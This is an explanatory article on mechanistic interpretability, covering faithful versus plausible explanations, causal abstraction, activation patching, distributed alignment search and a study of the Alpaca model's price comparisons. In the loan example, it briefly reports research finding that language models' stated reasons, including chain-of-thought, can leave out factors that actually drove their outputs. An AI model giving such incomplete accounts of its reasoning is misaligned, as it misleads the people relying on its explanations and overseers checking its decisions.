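# Mechanistic explanation of neural networks: approximate accounts of what a network computes, and when they justify trust

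## What a mechanistic explanation of a neural network is

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, into an output, such as a label, a next word or a decision. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the program until its outputs on example inputs are good. Because nobody writes the network's rules by hand, the people who trained it do not know how it works. A mechanistic explanation accounts for the network's behaviour by describing what each of its internal parts does and how they work together. The research field that looks for such explanations is called mechanistic interpretability.

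### From input to output

A neural network transforms data in a series of steps called layers. The input is first represented as a list of numbers, x, such as pixel brightnesses or an applicant's income and debts. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products along with a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. In symbols, h₁ = f(W₁x + b₁), where the weights W₁ and the constants b₁ are learned in training. The list h₁ is the input to the second layer, and so on to the last layer, whose numbers are the output. Each position in a layer's list is a neuron. The numbers that the network computes at an internal point while processing one input are called activations, and they vary with the input while the weights stay the same.

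In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza traces how an image-recognition network processes a picture. Small filters slide across the picture and respond to local patterns. The network sets negative responses to zero, a pooling step merges neighbouring values, and the next layer repeats the process on the result. Early layers respond to edges, lines and curves, and later ones to more complex shapes. A final step converts the last numbers into a probability for each label.

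Researchers also explain networks in terms of larger units, called features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in activation space rather than in a single neuron. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. They can test this claim by ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and observing the effect on the output. To remove the contribution, they replace the component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input.

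*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives the example of a language model that predicts "B" after the text "ABABA". The model uses attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Some heads search for a previous occurrence of "A", and others attend to whatever followed it. Researchers call the combination an induction head.

### Complete knowledge without understanding

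A neural network is a closed, deterministic system, as a post from the Stanford AI Lab points out, and anyone who has the weights can trace every operation from input to output. But people ask for explanations because they want to know whether the network is robust to certain kinds of input, treats all groups fairly, and is safe to deploy, and tracing the operations does not show this.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the study of neural networks with the natural sciences. Imprecise instruments limit a physicist, whereas a researcher who studies a network can read every value exactly, repeat every experiment perfectly, and change any number at any time. But this access doesn't by itself let the researcher predict the network's behavior, just as a physicist who could see and move every particle still could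 not predict the weather.

Testing the network from outside is useful but limited. Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that the range of possible inputs is usually too large to test exhaustively, so a system that passes its tests may still fail unpredictably on a new input.

### One refused loan, explained in several ways

An invented case, much tidier than any real one, makes the differences between kinds of explanation easier to see. Suppose a bank's network reads an applicant's income, debt and postcode, and training has left it with something close to the following procedure. It divides debt by income. It turns the postcode into an estimate, n, of the share of loans in that neighbourhood that go unpaid. Then it computes

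score = 0.6 − debt/income − 2n

and approves the loan if the score is above zero. An applicant with an income of 30,000, debts of 12,000 and a neighbourhood estimate of 0.15 scores 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1. The bank refuses.

Input-output explanations relate a network's inputs to its outputs without describing what happens inside it. Feature attribution methods give each part of the input a number for its influence on the result. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, does this by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one case. Here it would show that, for applicants close to this one, another 1,000 of debt lowers the score by about 0.033, another 1,000 of income raises it by about 0.013, and the postcode counts against the application. A counterfactual explanation would be that the application would have been approved if the applicant's income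 had been above 40,000. All of this is correct, and the counterfactual is probably what the applicant most wants to know. Kästner and Crook grant that LIME has helped people judge between rival classifiers, but they object that neither method shows how the internal structure gets from inputs to outputs, or how the system will behave in new contexts. In the loan case, the attribution shows that the postcode matters, but it would look much the same whether or not the network was using the postcode to guess the applicant's ethnicity.

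Researchers fooled CLIP, an image model trained to match pictures with text, into classifying an apple as a phone by sticking a paper label with the word "phone" on it. According to Kästner and Crook, the discovery of neurons inside CLIP that respond both to images and to text explained this mistake. Highlighting the label as the relevant part of the picture does not explain why the model relied on the label and ignored the fruit.

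If the bank's system were a language model, the applicant could ask it for its reasons. It might answer that the debts were too high for the income, which sounds sensible but leaves out the postcode. In the preprint of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite four studies from 2023 to 2025 for the view that models do not reliably describe the process behind their outputs, even in their "chain of thought", the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A model's account of its reasons may be true, but it needs to be checked against other evidence.

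A printout of all the weights and activations for this applicant has the opposite fault, because it omits nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that this input yields this output. Such an explanation exists for every network and every input, but it is neither concise nor illuminating.

The mechanistic explanation specifies the two intermediate quantities, which activations carry them, and how the last layer combines them. It also predicts the effects of changing those activations. If a researcher ablates the neighbourhood estimate by replacing it with the average over all applicants, say 0.05, the score should become 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the refusal should become an approval. An auditor could have learned without looking inside the network that swapping postcodes changes some decisions. The mechanism also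 shows what the network uses the postcode for, and gives a reason to expect it to treat untested applicants the same way.

### Mechanisms in philosophy and in networks

Philosophers developed this style of explanation by studying biology. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is the passing of a signal between nerve cells. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and so change its voltage. The entities are the cells, molecules and receptors, and the activities are releasing, diffusing and binding. Their organisation consists of the positions of the entities and the order and speed of events, so the cells must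 be close enough for the molecules to diffuse between them. A complete description covers every step from start to finish, so it has a gap if biologists know that one stage leads to another but cannot name the activity that connects them.

Rival definitions have appeared since the 1990s, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports that many philosophers have settled on a minimal one: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. This definition drops the requirement that a mechanism work regularly, so one that works only once still counts. It still ties each mechanism to a phenomenon, and relevance to that phenomenon determines which parts belong to the mechanism. A network therefore has separate mechanisms for separate phenomena, such as refusing loans or continuing a repeated pattern,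 and each may involve different parts.

Kästner and Crook propose that researchers investigate complex AI systems as biologists investigate organisms, using the same methods. Decomposition breaks a behaviour down into sub-functions, localisation assigns each sub-function to a part of the system, and recomposition builds the system back up from the pieces. They admit that this will often take more time and labour than using a ready-made attribution method.

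Rabiza spells out the correspondence for the image network described above. Its entities are neurons, filters, layers and circuits. Its activities are operations such as sliding a filter, zeroing negative values and pooling. The process starts when the trained network receives a picture and ends with the label probabilities. His main example is a 2021 study of curve detectors by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. They sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers of an image network called InceptionV1 into families and traced the weights that connect one family to the next. This gave them a short account in which simple edge-like filters feed into fragments of lines, the fragments combine into lines and early curves, and these combine into curves. The circuit formed during training without anyone designing it.

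A neuron in a program may not be an entity in the philosophers' sense, because it is a number in a computation and not a thing like a molecule. Rabiza concedes that the issue deserves more discussion and assumes that neurons are mathematical abstractions of parts of the physical hardware. The question seems to matter little for experiments, because researchers can still change an activation and observe the effects, as biologists want to do with a receptor.

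A second idea from outside computer science concerns the level at which the parts should be described. In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to networks. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, which in the loan case is whether an applicant is a good enough risk. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, here a ratio, a neighbourhood estimate and a weighted sum. The implementation level covers the matrix multiplications on computer chips. People can seem to have complete knowledge of a network without understanding it because they know essentially everything about its implementation and often very little about its algorithm. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations at the two upper levels that are detailed enough to run, like pseudocode that a programmer could turn into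 a working program. Stating precisely when such an algorithm correctly describes a network takes some mathematics. The two also warn that low-level facts may not add up to higher-level answers, just as it isn't generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics.

### What counts as mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions, and an explanation must meet all of them to count as mechanistic interpretability.

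A mechanistic explanation must be *model-level*, meaning that it concerns the network itself. A chatbot or an AI agent is a larger system that combines a network with prompts, tools and a procedure for choosing words. An explanation that infers the reasons for the system's behaviour from its chain of thought is therefore not model-level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that this restriction has a drawback, because people deal with systems, and an account of the network alone may explain little about a system that runs in loops, calls tools or works with other agents. They attribute the restriction to how the field happened to develop.

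The explanation must be *ontic*, meaning it refers to things that really exist in the model. The preprint gives a failed example in which a pen fell off a desk because "the aether" pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation puts the causes in the right order but fails because the aether doesn't exist. An explanation of the loan network that relies on a neighbourhood estimate fails in the same way if no activations encode that estimate.

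The third condition, *causal-mechanistic*, requires a chain of steps from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. Several respectable kinds of explanation do not meet it. Ice cream sales go up on days with shark attacks, but this correlation does not identify a cause. "The heart exists to pump blood" gives only a purpose, and "All metals expand when heated" only a law. A mechanistic explanation of why a heated metal rod gets longer is that its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average space between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think research that looks for human concepts in a network without tracing what they do there also fails this condition, though they do not think it worthless.

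Finally, the explanation must be *falsifiable*. Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), defines this as making testable predictions. "The network refuses applicants whom it rates unfavourably overall" is not falsifiable, because no decision could contradict it. The prediction about replacing the neighbourhood estimate can be tested, since the loan might still be refused after the replacement.

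Researchers often use the term "mechanistic interpretability" more loosely. Chris Olah coined it to distinguish the study of circuits from methods that highlight important pixels, and it first appeared publicly in a series of posts that began in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify four senses now in use. The narrow technical sense covers only work that finds causal mechanisms inside the network, while the broad technical sense covers any work that looks at a model's internals. The other two senses are cultural, and refer either to the output of one research community that grew out of AI safety or to the whole field of interpretability. Readers can therefore infer little from the label about whether anyone has tested a causal claim. Saphra and Wiegreffe also describe a proposal stricter than the narrow technical sense, which requires the complete causal path from input to output. The standard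 account of induction heads does not meet this requirement, because it does not explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pair. It would presumably also violate Ayonrinde and Jaburi's ban on gaps, if that ban were read strictly.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can have the right form and still be wrong about the network. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that researchers often conflated: plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because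 the judge acts on it with confidence.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that is supposed to highlight the words a model relied on. Instead, it highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though every highlight was false. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject any use of human judgement to test faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Faithfulness matters because trust is warranted only if it rests on how the system really works.

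A mechanistic explanation must match a network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. A network that adds 1, 3 and 5 may add the first two numbers and then the third, or the last two and then the first. Both orders give 9, so an explanation with the wrong order still predicts every output correctly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs behavioural faithfulness. They require a stronger property, explanatory faithfulness, which means that for inputs from a stated range, the intermediate values the explanation gives for each layer closely match the network's activations at that layer.

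An explanation can match a network's computation more or less closely. Because an explanation simplifies, it loses information, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that there will always be inputs on which it differs from the model. They think it pointless to keep showing that methods are not perfectly faithful, and ask for measures of when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs. The loan formula might be faithful enough for most salaried applicants, but it is undefined for someone with no income, because it divides by zero, while the network still returns a score.

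## When a simple algorithm describes what a network computes

A mechanistic explanation is often a short algorithm, such as the formula for the loan decision. Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory that defines when such an algorithm correctly describes the steps inside a network as well as its outputs. Under this theory, changing an internal part of the network must have the same effect as making the corresponding change to a variable in the algorithm.

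### Two causal models and a mapping

A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms, and each variable's mechanism computes its value from the values of other variables. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, neurons and outputs. A neuron's mechanism is the weighted sum and non-linear function that produce its activation. The algorithm that researchers propose as a description of the network, called the high-level model, is a second causal model with far fewer variables. In the loan case, these variables are the applicant's data, the ratio of debt to income, the neighbourhood estimate n, and the score.

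An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what its mechanism would have computed, while the other mechanisms compute their values as usual. We can intervene on the high-level model by setting n to 0.05, or on the network by overwriting the activations of a few neurons.

Researchers then have to state which parts of the network correspond to which variables of the algorithm. The technical literature calls this mapping an alignment. In the definition given by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) in *Causal Abstraction*, each high-level variable has its own group of neurons, and no neuron belongs to two groups. Each group has a function that translates its activations into a value of the variable. Neurons that match nothing in the algorithm go into a leftover group, which the mapping ignores.

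Together, these functions translate a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. Write τ for this translation, and ω for the translation of interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The high-level model H is an abstraction of the network N if every intervention i that has a translation satisfies

τ(run(N, i)) = run(H, ω(i))

On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network, lets it finish and translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the intervention first and then runs the algorithm. Suppose two neurons carry the neighbourhood estimate, and n is the sum of their activations. For the applicant the bank refused, the researcher sets the activations to 0.02 and 0.03, so n is 0.05. The formula then gives a score of 0.1, and the network's final state should translate into the same score.

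Some interventions on the network have no counterpart in the algorithm. If activations cannot be negative and the researcher fixes only one of the two neurons, at 0.02, n can still take any value from 0.02 upwards. An intervention on the algorithm either sets n to one value or leaves it free, so none corresponds to this case and the condition does not apply. Under Geiger and colleagues' rule, an intervention on the network counts if the network states it allows translate into exactly the algorithm states that some intervention on the algorithm allows.

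The choice of interventions determines how demanding the condition is. If researchers intervene only on the inputs, the condition requires only that the outputs agree, and researchers need not examine the inside of the network. Geiger and colleagues show that the fidelity measure of LIME, the attribution method from the loan example, is a condition of this kind, because it treats both the network and LIME's simple model as a single step from input to output.

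### Dropping variables, merging variables and merging values

A mapping of this kind always amounts to three successive simplifications. Researchers drop some variables, merge groups of the remaining ones into single variables, and merge values they do not need to distinguish.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the operations with bubble sort, a standard procedure for ordering a list. It compares the first two items, swaps them if they are in the wrong order, moves on to the next pair, and repeats the whole pass until nothing needs swapping. A full causal model has variables for each comparison, for the item that moves along the list, and for the list after each pass. Dropping the comparisons and the moving items (marginalisation) links each list directly to the next. Merging variables then gives each position in the list a single variable, whose value is the history of every item that stood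 there. Merging values reduces each history to the item on which it settles. The resulting model turns an unsorted list into a sorted one, which is enough to determine whether the list ends up in order but not how long the sorting takes.

Merging values can make an explanation better as well as shorter. In an example that Geiger and colleagues take from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Merging all the shades into "red" removes this error.

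But simplification can also remove something the network uses. Suppose X is either 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2. If a researcher merges the two values of X, the simplified model no longer determines whether Y is 2 or 3. The operations therefore yield a candidate model, and the researcher still has to check that it meets the condition.

### From causal modelling to neural networks

The theory began outside AI, with the question of when two causal models can describe the same system at different levels of detail. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) studied models in which each variable has an equation and some variables depend partly on chance. They called one model an exact transformation of another if intervening and then translating gives the same probability distribution as translating and then intervening. *Products, Abstractions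 and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) restates their condition using a map ω from low-level interventions to high-level ones. For any low-level intervention i, the translated low-level variables must have the same distribution under i as the high-level variables have under ω(i), and every high-level intervention must equal ω(i) for some i. Rubenstein and colleagues also required ω to preserve order, so that adding to a low-level intervention never removes anything from its high-level counterpart. They gave no criterion for choosing among the many exact transformations of a model, and they left the trade-off between accuracy and complexity to later work.

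In an exact transformation, a high-level variable may depend on the whole low-level state and need not correspond to any particular part of the system. In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern introduced a stricter definition, constructive abstraction, which gives each high-level variable its own cluster of low-level variables. According to Geiger and colleagues, the idea was implicit in work going back at least to 1994, and other researchers have applied causal abstraction to weather patterns and human brains.

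In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) turned constructive abstraction into an experimental method for neural networks. Researchers write down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, search for a mapping between its variables and parts of the network, and test the mapping by intervening on the network. In their main case, a network reads two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A known algorithm gives the right answers by working up a tree from words to phrases to whole sentences. A network based on BERT, a language model from the late 2010s, got 88% of the test pairs right and partly followed the structure of this algorithm. An LSTM, an older type of network, got 46% right and showed no such structure.

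*Causal Abstraction* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2025) leaves out chance, because a network's computation is deterministic. It adds interventions that edit a mechanism without replacing it entirely, which researchers need when several variables share the same neurons. It also brings ablation, causal scrubbing (a test that resamples activations throughout a network) and other techniques under one theory, and defines graded versions of the condition, for explanations that hold only approximately.

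### Swapping values between two runs

Activations can take endlessly many values, and most combinations of them never occur, so researchers usually test a hypothesis with interchange interventions, also called activation patching. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations at a chosen place. Then they run it on another input, the base, but replace the activations at that place with the recorded ones. They make the corresponding replacement in the high-level model and compare the outputs.

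Such a swap can distinguish between two orders of addition in a network that adds three numbers. The Stanford AI Lab post uses the base (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6). If a group of neurons carries the sum of the first two numbers, the swap replaces 4 with 9, and the network should output 9 + 5 = 14. If the same neurons carry the sum of the last two numbers, the swap replaces 8 with 11, and the output should be 1 + 11 = 12.

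Researchers specify which neurons belong to an intermediate variable and how the network's inputs correspond to the algorithm's. They then find how activations translate into values of the variable by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs. The activations on each input translate into the value the variable takes on that input. If two inputs produce the same activations but different values of the variable, no translation exists, and the algorithm is not an abstraction of the network under that mapping of neurons and inputs.

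Activations that no input produces have no translation in this scheme. Researchers use such activations to control models, for example in activation steering, where they add a fixed list of numbers to the activations to shift the output. Geiger and colleagues argue that steering does not by itself reveal how a network reasons, because it may change something that has the same value for every real input and so does not distinguish one input from another.

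Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output. For a set D of inputs and one variable Z, it is

IIA = (1/|D|²) × Σ [N's output on b with Z from s = H's output on b with Z from s]

where the sum runs over every base b and source s in D, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they do not. If the base and source were always the same input, the swap would change nothing and IIA would measure ordinary agreement on outputs. A network can therefore have perfect accuracy on its task and a low IIA for a given algorithm, which means that it solves the task in some other way or that the mapping is wrong.

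IIA is also a stricter test than a probe, a small model trained to read a property from the activations. A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the property. Geiger and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 by building a network in which the information the probe found had no effect on the output.

### A network that outputs the larger of two numbers

One example in *Causal Abstraction* is small enough to check by hand. The network takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has three hidden units:

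h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so h₃ is x₁ + x₂. At most one of h₁ and h₂ is above zero, and their sum is the absolute difference between the inputs. The three hidden values therefore add up to twice the larger input. The network outputs half of this total, which is the larger input.

There are at least two ways to explain how the network finds the larger of two positive numbers. Under hypothesis A, which is probably how most people would describe finding a maximum, the network compares the inputs and selects the larger one. Under hypothesis B, it adds the absolute difference between the inputs to their sum and halves the result. Both hypotheses match the network's output on every pair of positive numbers. In both, h₁ and h₂ together carry the intermediate variable, which is the result of the comparison in A and the absolute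 difference in B.

A swap separates them. Take the base (5, 3) and the source (1, 4).

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (5, 3) | 2 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Source (1, 4) | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 0 | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |

The second number is larger in the source, so under A the swap should make the network select the second number of the base, 3. Under B, the swap changes the difference to 3 but leaves the total at 8, so the output should be (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5. The network outputs 5.5, which it could not do by selecting 5 or 3.

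A fuller test uses all nine inputs whose two numbers come from {1, 2, 3}, which give 81 ordered pairs of base and source. Hypothesis B is right on all 81. After a swap, the network outputs (|s₁ − s₂| + b₁ + b₂)/2, where b₁ and b₂ are the base numbers and s₁ and s₂ are the source numbers. B makes the same calculation, so it would also be right for any other positive numbers.

Hypothesis A is right on 19 of the 81 swaps, an IIA of about 23%. Its prediction matches the network's output only when x₁ − x₂ is the same in the base and the source. The differences −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 occur in 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 of the nine inputs, so there are 1 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 19 such pairs. In these pairs h₁ and h₂ are also the same, so the swap changes nothing. A is wrong about all 62 swaps that change the hidden values.

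The score depends on the mapping as well as the algorithm. Suppose h₁ alone carries A's comparison, so that a positive h₁ means x₁ is larger. The IIA rises to 41 out of 81, about 51%, but A describes the network no better than before, because all 41 matches are swaps that leave h₁ unchanged. To interpret an IIA, researchers need to know what a worthless mapping would score.

The difference between the hypotheses would matter to an engineer who wanted the network to output the smaller number. If A were right, the engineer could just reverse the comparison. For the input (5, 3), this means replacing the hidden values 2 and 0 with 0 and 2, their values for the input (3, 5). But the output is then (0 + 2 + 8)/2 = 5, the same as before. Under B, the engineer would instead subtract the difference from the total, which gives (8 − 2)/2 = 3, the smaller number.

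In the preprint, Geiger and colleagues derive hypothesis A from this network by the three operations. They drop h₃, so the output takes x₁ + x₂ directly from the inputs. They merge h₁ and h₂ into one variable whose value is a pair of numbers. They then merge the possible pairs into two values, according to which input is larger. (They write the test for the larger input as h₁ ≥ 0, which is true of every ReLU output. The test h₂ = 0 gives the comparison they intend.) They call the result a constructive abstraction of the network. However, merging the pairs into two values discards the size of the difference between the inputs, and the output depends on that size.

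Their rule for which interventions count allows the swap that A gets wrong. Setting h₁ and h₂ to 0 and 3 fixes the comparison at "x₂ is larger" and fixes no other variable of A, so it translates into an intervention on A. Allowing only interchange interventions would not exclude the swap either, because the input (1, 4) produces these values. Hypothesis A would pass if only interventions on the inputs counted, but then it would describe only the network's behaviour.

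### Variables that span many neurons

The mappings so far give each variable its own neurons. Trained networks often use many neurons to represent one concept and use the same neuron for several concepts, as researchers proposed in the 1980s. Training rewards good outputs and does not specifically favor keeping each variable in separate neurons.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that decides whether two inputs are both true, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units:

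h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°

h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero, and it is right on all four possible inputs. The obvious hypothesis is that h₁ represents x₁ and h₂ represents x₂. We can test this by running the network on the base input (0, 1) and replacing h₁ with its value from the source input (1, 1). In the algorithm, the same swap changes x₁ from 0 to 1, so both inputs are true and it outputs "true". In the network, h₁ rises from −0.34 to 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. Since 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26, the network outputs "false".

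The hidden values are the inputs rotated by 20°, so rotating them back recovers x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first coordinate then turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives hidden values of 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to more than 1.8, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm does. The algorithm was a correct description, and the earlier test failed only because the researcher swapped a single neuron when the variable lay along a direction that involved both neurons.

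With a trained network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, learns it. Let h(b) and h(s) be the activations of a layer on the base and the source. Let R be a rotation matrix (strictly, an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles), and let P keep k chosen coordinates and set the others to zero. The activations after the swap are

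h* = R⁻¹[(I − P)R h(b) + P R h(s)]

where I is the identity matrix, so that I − P keeps the coordinates that P removes. The search runs as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates k for the variable, and start with an arbitrary rotation.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both sets of activations.
3. Replace the k coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish.
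4. Work out what the algorithm outputs after the same swap.
5. Adjust R to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's, and repeat with other pairs.

The quantity that the search reduces is

loss(R) = Σ CE(N's output after the swap, H's output after the swap)

where the sum runs over pairs of base and source. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is small when the network gives a high probability to the algorithm's answer. The adjustments follow the gradient of this loss, as in ordinary training, but they change only R and leave the network's weights alone. (A related method trains the network itself to match an algorithm.) If the algorithm has several intermediate variables, each has its own set of coordinates.

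Geiger and colleagues tried the search on two tasks. In the first, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For example, the answer for triangle, square, triangle, square is "true" because neither pair matches. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. For a small network trained on this task, the search found a mapping with an IIA of 100%. The second task is to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. The search also reached 100% on a language model trained for this task, where the intermediate variable was whether one word entails the other, as "dog" entails "mammal".

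The two perfect scores had different explanations, which IIA alone did not reveal. In the language model, the coordinates for "entails" broke down into separate representations of the two words, so the model was storing the words rather than the relation between them. In the other network, the coordinates for "this pair matches" did not break down into representations of the objects.

A failed search is weak evidence that an algorithm does not describe what the network computes, because the search may have missed a good mapping. That mapping may also be non-linear, which the theory in *Causal Abstraction* allows but a rotation cannot capture.

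### Alpaca and the price comparison

Early applications of causal abstraction used small models trained for one task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied it to Alpaca, a general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters, which was large for this kind of analysis at the time. They gave Alpaca a lower price, an upper price and an amount, and told it to answer "yes" only if the amount lay between the two prices. With prices of $1.30 and $8.55, for example, the right answer is "yes" for $3.50 and "no" for $9.50. They kept the two prices $2.50 to $7.50 apart because the model made errors outside this range. Alpaca's accuracy was 85%, although the paper's introduction describes it as near-perfect.

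Each layer of Alpaca has 4,096 activations for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the rotation matrix has about 16.8 million entries. In the original search, researchers had to choose the number of coordinates in advance and start again for each number they wanted to try. Wu and colleagues developed Boundless DAS, which learns this number during the search. It gives each coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it comes from the source. During training, the weights move toward 0 or 1 until each coordinate comes entirely from the base or entirely from the source.

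Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. They searched for mappings in seven of the model's 32 layers, at the tokens from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. For comparison, they measured the IIA with a random rotation in place of the learned one.

| Algorithm | Intermediate variable | IIA with random rotation | Highest IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
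| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower limit | about 0.50 | 0.85 or above |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | about 0.50 | 0.85 or above |
| Midpoint distance | The midpoint between the limits | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits as a single unit | about 0.60 | about 0.72 |

The two boundary algorithms score about 0.35 above a random rotation and the other two about 0.12 above, a wider gap than the one between their highest scores. None of the four was likely to score much above 0.85, because the algorithms always give the right answer and Alpaca does not. A swap can occasionally push the score higher by correcting a mistake Alpaca would have made.

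The two successful algorithms are compatible, because removing the upper-limit variable from the two-variable algorithm and leaving that check to the final step gives the one-variable algorithm. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks both limits, and they report that the mapping still worked when they changed the inputs and the instructions. Other researchers have since used distributed alignment search on language models. Geiger and colleagues cite 2023 work on sentiment and a 2024 benchmark of linguistic tasks.

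The Alpaca result is good evidence against the midpoint and bracket algorithms, at least as Wu and colleagues mapped them, but it covers a narrow behaviour. The task is a single yes-or-no question, on inputs chosen because the model usually handles them correctly. Each score is also the best of three runs of the search. The explanation identifies where Alpaca represents the results of the two comparisons and shows that the answer depends on them, but it does not describe how the model works out from the digits that 3.50 is more than 1.30.

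## How much an explanation may simplify

Causal abstraction requires every swap to succeed, so a single failure refutes the algorithm. By this standard, even the better explanations of Alpaca are false, since they fail on up to 15% of swaps. To use such an explanation anyway, researchers have to measure how far it departs from the network, and they need a reason to think it can still explain what the network computes despite its known faults.

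### Omission, error and limited range

An explanation can fall short of a full description of the network by omitting detail, containing errors or covering only some inputs, and the loan formula could do all three. It omits detail because it includes the neighbourhood estimate n but not the steps by which the network gets n from a postcode. This omission alone makes nothing in the formula false. If the network penalises very large debts more heavily than the formula does, the formula gives those applicants the wrong score. The formula also gives no score to applicants without an income. Stating this limit avoids a false claim about those applicants but leaves their scores unexplained.

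*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) distinguishes abstraction, which omits detail, from approximation, which introduces error. The ideal gas law involves both. Physicists assume that gas particles collide without friction, which is only approximately true. They then replace the energies of the individual particles with the temperature, a measure of their average kinetic energy. This step omits detail but adds no further error. Applying the law only to gases in equilibrium also limits its range.

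The size of the error depends on whether researchers abstract or approximate first. Beckers and colleagues prove that if researchers find an exact abstraction of the network and then replace it with an algorithm whose predictions are always within α of it, that algorithm is also within α of the network. But if they first replace the network with a slightly different one and then abstract from that, the error can grow, because the translation into high-level variables may magnify small differences. For example, scores of 0.001 and −0.001 are almost the same, but one translates into an approval and the other into a refusal. This matters for language models because researchers often study a more readable imitation of the network and record the difference as an error term.

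### Average error and worst-case error

Geiger and colleagues replace the exact condition with a graded one, which requires researchers to choose four things:

1. a similarity measure, which compares the translated state of the network with the state of the algorithm after the same intervention;
2. a probability distribution over interventions, which determines how much each one counts;
3. a summary statistic, such as the average, which turns all the comparisons into one number;
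4. a cutoff, η, above which the algorithm counts as an approximate abstraction of the network.

In the notation of the exact condition, the number is

S [ Sim( τ(run(N, i)), run(H, ω(i)) ) ], with i drawn from P

where Sim is the similarity measure, P the distribution and S the statistic. (If Sim measures distance, a lower number is better and the cutoff becomes an upper limit.) IIA is the special case in which Sim records only whether the outputs match and S is the average. Geiger and colleagues leave the choices open because the right ones depend on the use. For safety reasons, someone may need a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs and care less about others.

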